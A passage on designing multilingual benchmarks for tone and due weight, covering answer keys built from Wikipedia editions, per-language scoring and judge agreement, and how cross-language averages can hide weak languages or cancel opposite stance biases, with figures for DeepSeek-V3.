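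A fact that one language edition of Wikipedia leaves out may not belong in the article. Using the longest article, or the union of all the articles, as the answer key would reward a model for including everything. Comparing editions gives the test builder a list of candidate views, but someone still has to check how prominent each one is in reliable sources.

Combining the methods can make up for the failures of each one. To test tone, a builder can use mined local edits where there are enough of them and commissioned sentences elsewhere, and have native speakers check all the labels. To test due weight, the builder can draw up a shared list of views by comparing several editions, including some from uninvolved communities, and then check the list against sources in more than one language.

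### Scores for each language

A multilingual benchmark should publish a separate score for each language, along with the number of items, the margin of error and the judge's agreement with people in that language. Lim and Röttger checked their judge's agreement with people before using it. Its average F1 for the stance labels was 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese, so a weaker judge in one language is unlikely to explain the shifts they found.

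An average across languages can hide a poor result in a language with little data. The models trained on mWNC sentences were right 73% of the time in English, 63% in Portuguese and 58% in Vietnamese. Weighting each language by its share of the sentences used to build these models would give a combined accuracy of 73%, the same as for English alone. Weighting the languages equally gives 65%, which doesn't match the accuracy in any of them.

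Averaging across languages can also cancel out opposite biases. On the China-related issues, 34% of DeepSeek-V3's answers in English were against and 16% were in favour. In Chinese, 38% were in favour and 15% against. Averaged over the two languages, 27% were in favour and 24% against, which looks almost balanced. A benchmark that publishes an average should show the score for each language beside it.
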